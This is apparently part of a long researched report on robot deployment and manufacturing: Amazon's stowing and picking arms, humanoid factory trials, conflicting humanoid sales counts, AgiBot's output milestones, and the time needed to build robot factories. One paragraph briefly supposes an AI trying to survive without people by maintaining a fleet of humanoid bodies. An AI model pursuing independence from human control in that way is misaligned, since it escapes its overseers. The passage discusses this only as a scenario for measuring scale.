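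Vulcan, an arm with force sensors, does some of the hardest grasping. It puts items into crowded fabric shelves or takes them out, mainly in the top and bottom rows, where workers would have to climb or crouch. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the item types in its warehouses at speeds comparable to its employees', Digital Commerce 360 reports. The picking version handles items up to five pounds and 14 inches, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

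*Stow*, a 2025 paper by Amazon engineers (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues), also gives unusually detailed results for the stowing job. A person checks each incoming item and places it on a conveyor, which takes it to a rack of 32 slots. Cameras photograph the shelves through their elastic bands, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each bin. The software then chooses the item and bin that should give the most items stowed per hour, allowing for the chance of failure. One machine hooks the bands open while an arm pushes the bin's contents aside with a thin metal plank. Small conveyor belts in the arm's gripper then feed the new item into the gap.

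Human observers at a working warehouse checked 100,000 attempts by a robot to stow items in bins. The robot stowed the item correctly 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3% of attempts, it failed to stow the item but kept hold of it, so the system could try again later. Something fell to the floor in 3.8% of attempts, and the robot damaged goods in 0.24%. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when the bin already had enough space, and 67% of the time when it had to sweep other items aside.

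Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's results are consistent with that estimate only if reliability means not damaging anything, which the robot managed 99.8% of the time, and are well below it if reliability means completing the task on each attempt. Avoiding damage may matter more to Amazon, since Hudson and colleagues say that damage above a very low level would make the system commercially unviable, while a failed attempt mostly wastes time.

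Each robot cell stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, while people working on the same floor averaged 243. One person feeds three robot cells and so supports about 672 stowed items an hour, nearly three times what one person stows by hand. That comparison leaves out technicians, as well as liquids and other goods that the robot can't take and people still stow.

Picking was less reliable. According to Amazon figures reported by Huxiu, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to extract an item (90.9%) from January to March 2025. About 19.4% of requests went to people without an attempt because the software could not plan a movement. If all the other requests led to an attempt, the robot filled about 73% of all requests. Each failure can also require an extra trip to bring the whole set of shelves to a human worker, which adds to traffic on the floor.

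These robots also create work for technicians. Amazon says that its most automated warehouses typically need 30% more reliability, maintenance and engineering staff (JawaPos, *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang*, 2026). Before Del Rey toured one of the company's newer sites, his hosts told him that one of the robotic systems was down and that staff were fixing it (*Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout*, 2024).

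Amazon's plans for Vulcan have slipped too. Fortune reported in May 2025 that more sites in the United States and Germany would get the robot in 2026, before a global rollout. By October 2026 it was still working in Spokane and Hamburg, and Amazon planned wider use in 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, on its website in October 2025 (Greenawalt, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, 2025). According to an update the following February, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in operations but is keeping the underlying technology.

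Amazon expects its fleet of a few thousand robot arms to more than double during 2026. That is the pace of growth the rapid-buildout view requires, but one company adding to a small fleet is far short of an industry doubling its output.

### Boxes and totes

Boston Dynamics' Stretch has the simpler job of unloading cardboard boxes from shipping containers. Rivière and Denain report that it works at warehouses for customers such as Gap, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and appears to be faster than a person. An employee still has to bring it to the right container. Their estimate of over 99% reliability is more plausible here than for Vulcan, because boxes are rigid and a container holds little else, but it is still based on interviews rather than published counts.

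Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, moves totes, the plastic bins that carry goods around a warehouse, for the logistics company GXO. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), from a market-research blog, reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there under a paid contract. The contract makes this better evidence than a demonstration, but the total doesn't show how many robots did the work, how long they took or how often people helped. At its measured rate, one of Amazon's stowing cells would handle 100,000 items in about 450 hours, though an item and a full tote are very different loads.

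### Humanoids in factories

Figure's robot at BMW is the best-documented case in a car plant. Centrum.cz reports that a Figure 02 loaded sheet-metal parts for eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 parts, which went into 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds.

Those 1,250 hours are about 16% of all the hours in eleven months, or a little over five hours per weekday. Amazon's engineers required their stowing robot to work more than 20 hours a day, seven days a week. A robot working as few hours as BMW's would be far too expensive in the worked example above, but BMW was running a trial and may not have been trying to save money. The trial shows that a humanoid can do one factory job for most of a year. It is much weaker evidence about speed, because car makers almost never publish how long a person takes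 to do the same job. Centrum.cz also reports that humanoids slow down or stop when the part or its position changes.

CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and says they succeed 99% of the time at human speed. Rivière and Denain think this is notable because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. If the claim is right, humanoids are already doing a kind of assembly that most laboratory robots can't. But the figures are CATL's own and have not been independently checked. Even at 99%, a robot that plugs in 1,000 connectors a shift would get about ten wrong.

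Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that car makers are still at the trial stage with humanoids, with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots" at their factories (The Business Times, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*). She also said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work because their buyers wanted them for research or to record training data. By comparison, a car plant can have hundreds of ordinary robot arms, and Renault has 11,000 conventional industrial robots across its factories.

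Car makers say they will use more humanoid robots. Renault wants ten Calvin humanoids, made by the French company Wandercraft, in operation by the end of 2026 and 350 in its French and Spanish plants a year later, though it says human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable. Hyundai plans to put Boston Dynamics' Atlas to work from 2028, and Toyota plans to use humanoids across its global plants from the same year (Youd, 2026, *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028*). Volvo Cars is training Hexagon's AEON humanoids for manufacturing at its plant in Ghent (Leggett, 2026, *Volvo Cars trains Hexagon Robotics’ humanoids for manufacturing*).

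Renault's target is the most informative of these because it has a number and a near date. If Renault meets it, at least one car maker will have gone well beyond the trials Bieller describes. According to Centrum.cz, no company has yet publicly documented that a humanoid pays for itself on a production line. Huang (2026) reports in *AI and robots force an auto industry reckoning* that most manufacturers still prefer machines built for a particular task. That matches Lee's expectation of cheap specialised machines with people beside them.

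### How long working prototypes take to spread

Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He points to Starship's delivery robots and Waymo's taxis, which both worked years before they became common.

The comparison with Starship still held in early 2026. Rivière and Denain found that delivery robots were completing orders for paying customers, but only in small zones of a few cities. Uber Eats had used wheeled robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years and planned to expand. The robots were generally reliable but occasionally got stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Waymo is now a somewhat weaker warning, because Rivière and Denain describe self-driving cars as already widely deployed. But that deployment came about a decade after Waymo's software could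 handle 99% of cases, and most taxis still have drivers.

Amazon's picking arms may be a better precedent than either, because researchers measured their performance along the way. In 2015 Amazon held a contest for robots that could take varied products from shelves. The best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could pick about 400 with very few errors, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). The 2016 winner reached about 100 an hour, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). By March 2025 Amazon's stowing robot, Vulcan, worked at 92% of human speed, and its wider use is due two years after that. The tasks differ, so these rates don't form a single series, but it took roughly a decade to get from a contest robot to one nearly as fast as the people beside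 it.

Amazon's wheeled robots spread much faster once they worked. After buying their maker, Kiva, in 2012, Amazon developed a new model, Hercules, with half the parts of its predecessor. In 2017 it put Hercules into six European sites within three months, according to Huxiu. Those robots drive on a floor Amazon laid out for them and never have to grasp anything. This suggests that much of the delay in Lee's examples comes from making machines reliable in places their owners do not control, and less from building more of them.

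Cotra's reply to Lee fits this reading. She points out that engineers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but coding, conversation and essay writing arrived at around the same time because developers trained one kind of model on very broad data. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Starship and Waymo each spent years on the rare cases in a single job. If a general-purpose model learned from rare cases in thousands of jobs, it might start each new job much closer to the reliability required. The last stage could then take months rather than years.

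Generalist's 99% success rates after about an hour of robot data offer some support for this, as does DYNA's laundry work. The evidence from Amazon is more mixed. The company uses a foundation model in Sparrow, another of its arms, so that engineers don't have to write rules for every product. But Hudson and colleagues credit the shape of their robot with making stowing possible. Adding a learned model of which attempts would succeed raised the stowing rate by about 7%. A similar change to Robin, an arm that lifts packages, raised its success rate from 92.3% to 93.7%. These gains are useful but small. However, each model was trained for a single job, and a large general-purpose model might do much better.

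Better software would also leave some costs in place. In the worked example, a perfect model that made the robot as fast as a person and removed the need for an attendant would cut the cost per useful hour from $40 to $14, well below the worker's $30. But if the robot wore out after one year instead of four, the cost would be $38 even with perfect software. Cotra's argument therefore works well for durable robots, while Lee's emphasis on durability matters most for robots that wear out quickly. The published results cover far more hours for warehouse arms than for humanoids. The best-documented humanoid run, at BMW, equals about three months of work at the example's 5,000 hours a year.

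The wage comparison might not matter to an AI trying to survive without people. Lee grants that if it needed only about a thousand humanoid bodies, it could keep repairing or replacing robots that broke down every week. But he thinks it would need the equivalent of tens of millions of people, and at that scale the repairs would themselves require an enormous workforce.

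## How many robots are made, and who buys them

Most of the tens of millions of robots made each year are vacuum cleaners and drones. Manufacturers sell hundreds of thousands of factory arms a year and only tens of thousands of humanoids.

### Industrial robots

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The operational stock grew by 9%, or about 420,000, to 5 million, so roughly 180,000 of the new robots replaced robots that went out of use. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026), a compilation of public statistics, puts the stock a year earlier at about 4.66 million.

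| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

Almost all the growth came from China. It installed 295,000 of the roughly 542,000 robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). All other countries together installed about 247,000 in 2024 and, if the 2025 total was close to 600,000, about the same number in 2025. Installations fell in Japan and Germany by about as much as they rose in the United States and India.

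Three groups of manufacturers buy nearly three quarters of China's robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that, of the 354,000 robots sold in China, electrical and electronics firms bought 96,400, the car industry 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. The car industry bought 38% more than the year before, and metal and machinery firms 44% more. Chinese robot makers supplied 195,000 of the total, but foreign suppliers' sales in China grew faster, by 27%.

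These customers order robots when they build or refit plants, so sales follow their investment plans. Brazil's car industry more than tripled its installations in one year, and the IFR thinks investment by Chinese car makers was the likely cause. South Korea's installations have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019, but the IFR expects new car-industry investment to raise them in 2027. Sales figures therefore measure demand rather than production capacity, and the 27% jump in foreign suppliers' sales suggests the industry had some spare capacity.

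The IFR's forecasts have recently been too low. Inzonex reports that the IFR had expected 575,000 installations in 2025, or growth of about 6%, and actual growth was nearly twice that. The IFR now forecasts 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies about 750,000 in 2028 if growth is even. Growth from 2025 to 2029 would average a little under 8% a year, and at that rate installations double in about nine years. At 2025's 11% growth, they would double in between six and seven years. *AI 2027* describes a million robots a month, about 20 times the 2025 installation rate, though it counts many kinds of robot. The IFR expects AI to make robots easier to program and useful to more customers, but its forecast doesn't allow for a sudden leap in what robots can do.

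### Why counts of humanoids disagree

Counts of humanoid robots sold in 2025 range from the IFR's 7,000 to over 18,000.

The IFR's count excludes many of the best-selling humanoid robots. Its release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) covers only full-size humanoids, taller than 140 centimetres, that are meant for commercial and professional work other than research and entertainment. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* says the count also leaves out consumer and military robots but includes robots with wheels instead of legs. Small humanoids are a large part of the market. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, names Unitree's G1 and AgiBot's X series as the main small models, and AAP's *The First Hong Kong Embodied AI Industry Summit* (2026) describes the X series as half-size.

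The IFR's rule about purpose refers to a robot's intended use, but buyers may use it for something else, so many of the 7,000 could end up in research or recording training data, as Bieller said. The IFR also collects its service-robot data from a sample of 238 suppliers and doesn't scale the results up to the whole industry, so it may miss some makers.

Market researchers count more kinds of humanoid and get higher totals. Omdia estimates 13,000 shipments in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that makers produced about 16,000, and Counterpoint Research's growth forecast for 2026 implies a similar number. IDC (2026) counts more than 18,000 shipments. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) puts China's total at 14,400 a year, or eight out of every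 ten humanoids made, which also implies about 18,000 worldwide.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese. Omdia gives AgiBot a little over 5,100 robots and Unitree 4,200, according to Emirates7. The trade publication Controls, Drives & Automation says each company shipped over 5,000 and the two together over 11,000, which is about 1,700 more than Omdia's total. Because the industry is growing so fast, it also matters whether a firm counts robots made or robots shipped.

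The same pattern appears in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counts about 19,100 shipments, while Counterpoint Research counts over 22,000. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's figures as about 8,400 for AgiBot and 5,900 for Unitree. Counterpoint counts about 9,700 for AgiBot and more than 7,000 for Unitree. These two companies account for about 2,400 of the 2,900-robot difference, so the firms largely agree on the total for other manufacturers. Both find that shipments nearly quadrupled in a year.

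Smart Analytics Global says Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought more than 85%. TechRepublic reports that new US rules generally prevent new foreign-made advanced robots from getting the authorisation they need for import or sale. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the US and China both build robots very quickly, but only China currently has a sizeable humanoid industry to start from.

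### What buyers do with humanoids

The two research firms seem to contradict each other about how the robots are used. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. Counterpoint Research says more than 60% went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research. It puts another 19% in service and guidance, 13% in manufacturing, and 5% in warehousing and logistics.

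The difference between their totals is too small to explain this. Even if every robot outside Counterpoint's entertainment and research categories counted as industrial or commercial, that would be at most 8,800 robots (40% of 22,000), or only 46% of Smart Analytics Global's total. To reach 70%, Smart Analytics Global must be counting as industrial or commercial at least 4,500 robots that Counterpoint would class as entertainment, research or data production.

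Smart Analytics Global's figures for Unitree support the same conclusion. Unitree made 31% of the robots Smart Analytics Global counted, and a substantial share of Unitree's went to education, research and performance, according to a *South China Morning Post* report quoted in Human Progress' *Global humanoid robot shipments surge*. Even if all the other makers' robots, the remaining 69%, had an industrial or commercial use, some of Unitree's would have to as well.

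The most likely explanation for the gap between the two figures is that "commercial" covers any robot that a business uses to make money. AgiBot's small X2, for example, is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. These companies are commercial customers, but Counterpoint would class their robots as entertainment. The same could apply to firms that buy robots to record training data. This is a guess, because TechRepublic does not define the category.

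Counterpoint's categories are more useful for judging how AI might expand industry, because they separate factory work from shows. Manufacturing and logistics together took 18% of the humanoids it counted, or about 4,000 robots in six months. Factories installed about 300,000 industrial robots in an average six months of 2025. That is a little over one humanoid for factories and warehouses per 100 new industrial robots, and many of these humanoids are in trials.

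Their share appears to be rising. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and similar uses accounted for more than 85% of humanoids in 2025. The fall from that figure to Counterpoint's just over 60% may exaggerate the change, because the two firms use different categories, but Counterpoint's own figures also show a moderate decline.

AgiBot described some of the factory work in a March 2026 announcement (AGIBOT, 2026). Its wheeled G2 robots load and unload tablets at testing stations for the electronics maker Longcheer. At Joyson Electronics, a car-parts supplier, the same model does an assembly job in as little as 13 seconds and succeeds more than 99% of the time. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot's first workstation took about four months to start work, and later ones took one or two weeks each.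 These are AgiBot's own figures. Because the later workstations were copies of the first, a new kind of job might take another four months.

Much of the other demand may not last. Controls, Drives & Automation attributes the 2025 market to early research, publicity and trials by curious buyers, and says Chinese government support was the main reason for the industry's rapid growth. A company that wants publicity needs only a few robots. Demand for robots to record training data is more relevant to the rapid-buildout view, because the data could help make later robots useful, but those buyers will also stop if the robots don't improve.

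### AgiBot's first 20,000 robots

AgiBot's production milestones indicate how fast the largest maker is growing. The company took nearly two years to make its first 1,000 robots and about another year to reach 5,000. It announced the 5,000th on 8 December 2025 (AGIBOT, 2025). The 10,000th left the line on 28 March 2026 and was announced two days later (OFweek, *AGIBOT Rolls Out Its 10,000th Humanoid Robot*, 2026). The company announced the 15,000th on 28 June (AGIBOT, 2026) and handed the 20,000th to a theme park on 24 September (Le Fil Robotique, *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot*, 2026).

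| Robots made | Date | Days for the latest 5,000 | Robots per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 December 2025 | | |
| 10,000 | 28 March 2026 | 110 | 45 |
| 15,000 | 28 June 2026 | 92 | 54 |
| 20,000 | 24 September 2026 | 88 | 57 |

AgiBot made only about 11 robots a day during most of 2025, and its daily output roughly quadrupled around the end of that year. Growth has been much slower since then. Daily output rose only about 20% from one interval to the next, and then about 5%, although the company said in its June announcement that the 15,000th robot "further extended this acceleration". At the average rate of growth since the winter, daily output would take about 20 months to double.

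The last interval is uncertain because 24 September is a delivery date. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, from late October, says only that the 20,000th robot left the line in September. If it left at the start of the month, the rate was as high as 77 a day and growth had slowed less. The milestones also don't show what held output back, which could have been parts, factory space or orders.

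The total may also include machines that aren't humanoids. The March announcement was for AgiBot's 10,000th "humanoid robot", but the June one used only the word "robot", and the AAP list of AgiBot's products includes four-legged robots and cleaning machines. The milestones imply that AgiBot made about 9,000 robots of all kinds in the first half of 2026, which is between the two research firms' counts of its humanoid shipments. Counterpoint's 9,700 is also the number AgiBot reports, so it may not be an independent estimate.

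### Whether a $2,900 robot should count

PrimeBOT, a Chinese brand of personal robots, announced its 5,000th machine on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th two weeks later (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). That is about 357 robots a day, six times AgiBot's rate. Prices start at 19,999 yuan, about $2,900. The robots come from Swancor, a materials company that AgiBot acquired in 2025, and production reached 10,000 within two months of their launch, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026).

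The IFR's rules would exclude all of these machines, whatever their height, because they are consumer products. A count of every human-shaped robot would include them, and they would add more than 50% to Smart Analytics Global's worldwide count for the first six months of the year.

The price of PrimeBOT's robots suggests that they are very different from working humanoids. AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan, or about 200,000 yuan per robot. That somewhat overstates the price of a robot, because AgiBot also sells other things, but it is ten times PrimeBOT's starting price. The humanoid systems that NEXERY priced for car plants cost at least 30 times as much as a PrimeBOT robot.

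Industry observers cited by Zhang expect consumer robots like PrimeBOT's to go to homes, shops and schools. These robots would be evidence of a growing industrial workforce only if they could do paid work for months, as Digit does when it moves totes. That ability matters more than price or size, so a small robot could count, unlike a full-size one that only dances.

PrimeBOT's figures are more informative about manufacturing. They show that a Chinese company can very quickly raise output of a new, cheap robot from nothing to thousands a month, which the case for a rapid buildout depends on. A humanoid that can lift heavy parts all day needs stronger joints and more testing, so its maker might not be able to raise output nearly as fast. Production may also have been unusually high in the two weeks before a publicised milestone.

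### Targets and results

Robot makers often announce production targets, and Tesla has missed by the widest margin. In March 2025, Elon Musk told staff he hoped the company would make about 5,000 Optimus humanoids that year. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that Tesla had nearly 5% of the world market in 2025, which is fewer than 800 robots out of about 16,000. This estimate may be too high, since the five largest producers that year were all Chinese, according to Controls, Drives & Automation.

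Tesla was no longer in Counterpoint's top five in the first half of 2026. Leju Robotics took fifth place with 650 robots, so Tesla and Figure each shipped fewer than that by Counterpoint's count. A count of shipments could miss robots that Tesla builds for its own factories. But GDN Online reports that Smart Analytics Global's figures also put Tesla, Figure and Agility far behind the Chinese leaders.

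Chinese makers have done better. By Omdia's count, Unitree shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for its industrial humanoid, the Walker S, from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. Counterpoint Research estimates that UBTECH had 4.4% of the market in the first half of the year, or a little under 1,000 robots. Even if all of those were Walker S robots, UBTECH would have to deliver about four times as many in the second half to reach its target.

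AgiBot made its 10,000th robot a quarter ahead of schedule, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese startup Agibot reaches 10,000th robot production milestone* (2026). By July it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. At 57 a day it would make only about 19,500, less than half the lower figure. PrimeBOT could make up the difference. If Swancor kept up its early November rate, it would have made nearly 29,000 consumer robots by the end of December, bringing the combined total to about 48,000. Whether AgiBot meets its target may therefore depend on whether it counts a $2,900 personal robot.

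Outside forecasters, by contrast, have tended to forecast too low. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese makers would ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It then raised the figure to 28,000 and, in June, to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The January forecast was slightly below the 14,400 that Xinhua reports for China's annual shipments, though the bank may count fewer kinds of robot. Global forecasts for 2026 now range from Counterpoint's 50,000 to the 90,000 that Reuters attributes to Bank of America.

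### How fast production is doubling

Epoch AI estimates 2025 production and recent growth for five kinds of robot:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

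Output of two of these kinds of robot is already growing faster than the yearly doubling in the rapid-buildout view, but they are the two with the lowest output. The figure for arms is slightly out of date because Epoch AI published it before the IFR reported more than 600,000 installations for 2025.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to distrust the six-month doubling time of humanoid production. First, the starting numbers were tiny, and a company can go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand far more easily than from 500,000 to a million. Second, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so their orders are weak evidence of demand for robots that do useful work. If the trend continued to 2031, the world would be making about 75 million humanoids a year, a figure Epoch AI calls much more speculative than its extrapolations for other robots.

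Epoch AI still counts the trend in humanoid robot output as some evidence for rapid growth. Output has risen faster than it did for many products at a similar stage, and makers have so far had little reason to invest in highly automated production lines. If humanoids became useful, such investment could keep output growing quickly.

Epoch AI considers four-legged robots a better guide because customers buy them to inspect sites and guard property. Output has risen from a few thousand a year to 81,000. Chinese makers, led by Unitree, have cut prices to more than 90% below Boston Dynamics's, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600. This shows that robot output can double in less than a year when the machines are cheap and useful. But a patrol robot mainly has to walk and carry a camera, which doesn't require hands.

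Makers of robot arms already produced close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s. Output then levelled off for a long time, until purchases by China's factories made it grow again in the 2010s. A mature robot industry can therefore speed up when a large new group of customers appears, though arms still had the slowest growth in the table.

The 2026 data fit the six-month doubling so far. By Smart Analytics Global's count, shipments of humanoids nearly quadrupled from 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 in the first half of 2026. The second half of the year will be a harder test. The firm expects nearly 60,000 for the whole year, or about 41,000 in the second half. If AgiBot stayed at 57 robots a day, it would make about 10,500 of those, and all other makers together would have to ship nearly three times as many as they did in the first half. To meet Counterpoint's forecast of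 just over 50,000, they would have to ship only about 40% more. Including PrimeBOT's machines would make either total much easier to reach, but it wouldn't add many robots that can work in a factory.

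## How long robot factories take to build and reach full output

A robot maker can raise output for a while by adding shifts and using its existing lines more fully. After that, it needs new lines and usually new buildings. Epoch AI concludes that even if robots suddenly became much more capable, production could not rise far above its current trend until new factories opened.

### The stages of a factory project

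A company first has to find a site and get permits. It then puts up a building, or takes over an existing one, and orders the machines that will make and test the parts. When the machines arrive, engineers install them and check that each one works accurately enough. The company also hires and trains staff. The period between the first product and the planned rate of output is called the ramp-up.

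Some of this work can overlap. A company can order machines and train workers while the building goes up, and Epoch AI thinks most jobs in a robot factory need too little specialised skill for training to cause delay. But engineers can't install machines before there is a floor to put them on, and the ramp-up can't start before the machines work. Roughly, then:

total time = permits + the longest of (building, equipment delivery, hiring) + installation and testing + ramp-up

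In a hypothetical project, permits take 3 months, the building 7, delivery of the machines 9, hiring 4, installation and testing 4, and the ramp-up 12. Construction and hiring overlap with other steps, so the total is 3 + 9 + 4 + 12 = 28 months. Halving the ramp-up would save six months, but doubling the speed of construction would save no time, because the machines would still take nine months to arrive.

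AI could probably shorten design and planning the most. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), the first NEO humanoid took a year to go from computer drawings to its first steps, while the latest version took a month. 1X attributes the speedup to having a prototype line next to the machines that cut its parts. Better planning could also let companies order equipment earlier, but it couldn't shorten the wait for a machine-tool supplier with a full order book. Permits depend on governments, which is why the *AI 2027* scenario includes special economic zones.

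The ramp-up is harder to judge, because it involves both engineering work and waiting for tests to finish. Figure says its diagnostic software can trace the cause of a robot's failure in minutes, and an AI might redesign the part the same day. The new part would still need a long endurance test, although running many robots at once would reveal common faults sooner. Figure makes each new robot squat, jog and do shoulder presses for thousands of cycles before approving it.

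### Building a plant or converting one

Epoch AI estimates that a new robot factory could take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. The estimate for China rests mainly on Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which took 8 months to go from groundbreaking to trial production and much longer to reach full output. Car assembly is a reasonable comparison because it resembles humanoid robot assembly more than most factory work does.

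Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which Epoch AI says takes 6 to 10 months. Its example is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, where it estimates that converting 3 million square feet from petrol to electric vehicles takes 8 to 10 months. That may be Ford's planned schedule rather than the time the conversion actually took. It is also for a change from one kind of car to another, rather than from cars to robots.

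Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is a better test because Tesla converted a car line there to make its Optimus humanoid. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X, and the last ones left the line in early May, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla cleared out the old line in 46 days. By 21 October, about five and a half months after the last car, Tesla had started making robots there. That is slightly faster than Epoch AI's range, but Tesla could order equipment before it stopped making cars, and it had not finished installing the equipment by October.

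Two new plants were also set up quickly. Gasgoo's *XPENG Robots Enter Mass Production Sprint Phase* reports that the Chinese carmaker XPeng broke ground on a humanoid factory in Guangzhou in February 2026. *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* (Lambert, 2026) reports that XPeng's IRON robot came off a new line in the same city in September. If that line is on the February site, the project took about seven months. 1X says it set up its factory in Hayward, California, in three months and received its final permits in January 2026. Three months is far less than two years, but the factory covers only 58,000 square feet, about 2% of the area of Ford's Louisville plant.

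These cases make the one-year conversion in *AI 2027* look less extreme. A company with money and a suitable building can have a robot line running within a year, even in California and with human managers. But to reach the scenario's output for the end of 2028, the converted factories would also have to ramp up very quickly.

### The space and workers for ten million robots a year

Epoch AI estimates the floor space for mass production from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' factory for its Digit humanoid. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumes that the target is too optimistic and that the factory will reach 60% of it:

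6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year

Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year. If humanoid factories made 0.09 robots per square foot, producing 10 million a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 37 plants the size of Ford's in Louisville.

Epoch AI compares this to 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas, which implies 5.5 million square feet each. Tesla's capacity figures fit that comparison. Its update for the second quarter of 2026 listed annual capacity in Texas of more than 250,000 Model Ys, 125,000 Cybertrucks and 125,000 Cybercabs. The total is at least 500,000 vehicles a year, or about 0.09 per square foot if the plant has the implied area.

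Tesla's robot plans don't match Epoch AI's estimate of output per square foot at all. Tesla wants to make a million robots a year in the part of its Fremont factory where it used to build two car models. At Epoch AI's density, that would take 11 million square feet, twice the implied size of the whole Texas plant. Tesla's long-term target for a separate robot factory in Texas is 10 million a year, which Epoch AI expects would take 20 huge plants. Either Tesla's targets are unrealistic or it expects to fit far more production into each square foot. Some increase is plausible, since a humanoid is much smaller than a car. 1X's stated capacity of 10,000 robots a year works out at 0.17 per square foot, nearly twice Epoch AI's density, even though 1X makes its own motors and batteries in the building.

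However, both the 0.09 and the 0.17 come from targets. Epoch AI puts RoboFab's actual output at 150 to 500 robots a year, or at most 0.007 per square foot. At that rate, making 10 million robots a year would take at least 1.4 billion square feet. Nobody would build that much space to run it so far below capacity, but the estimate depends heavily on factories reaching a rate that RoboFab hasn't come near.

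Epoch AI assumes 2,000 construction workers per plant, or 40,000 for all 20. It expects another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, because battery plants need about as many people to operate as to build, and car plants need two or three times as many. The upper figure may be too low. Agility plans to have 500 people at RoboFab, and the same number per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 across 110 million square feet. Epoch AI acknowledges that RoboFab has more workers per square foot than car plants, and notes that large factories benefit from economies of scale. Scaling up from 1X, which has about 200 people for a stated capacity of 10,000 robots, would give 200,000 workers.

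A company would struggle to find and train 800,000 workers within a year, though needing even that many would not make the plan impossible. 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, already says that American manufacturers need much more skilled labour to expand as he wants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026).

### What the announced plants have produced

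| Plant | Started | First robots | Stated yearly capacity or target | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X, Hayward | Final permits January 2026 | By April 2026 | 10,000 | — |
| Figure, BotQ | Announced March 2025 | — | 12,000 | About 120 in March 2026 |
| Agility, RoboFab | — | — | 10,000 | 150–500 a year |
| Tesla, Fremont | Last cars May 2026 | October 2026 | 1 million | — |
| Tesla, Texas | Under construction | Due about summer 2027 | 10 million | None yet |
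| XPeng, Guangzhou | Groundbreaking February 2026 | September 2026 | — | Mass production due January 2027 |

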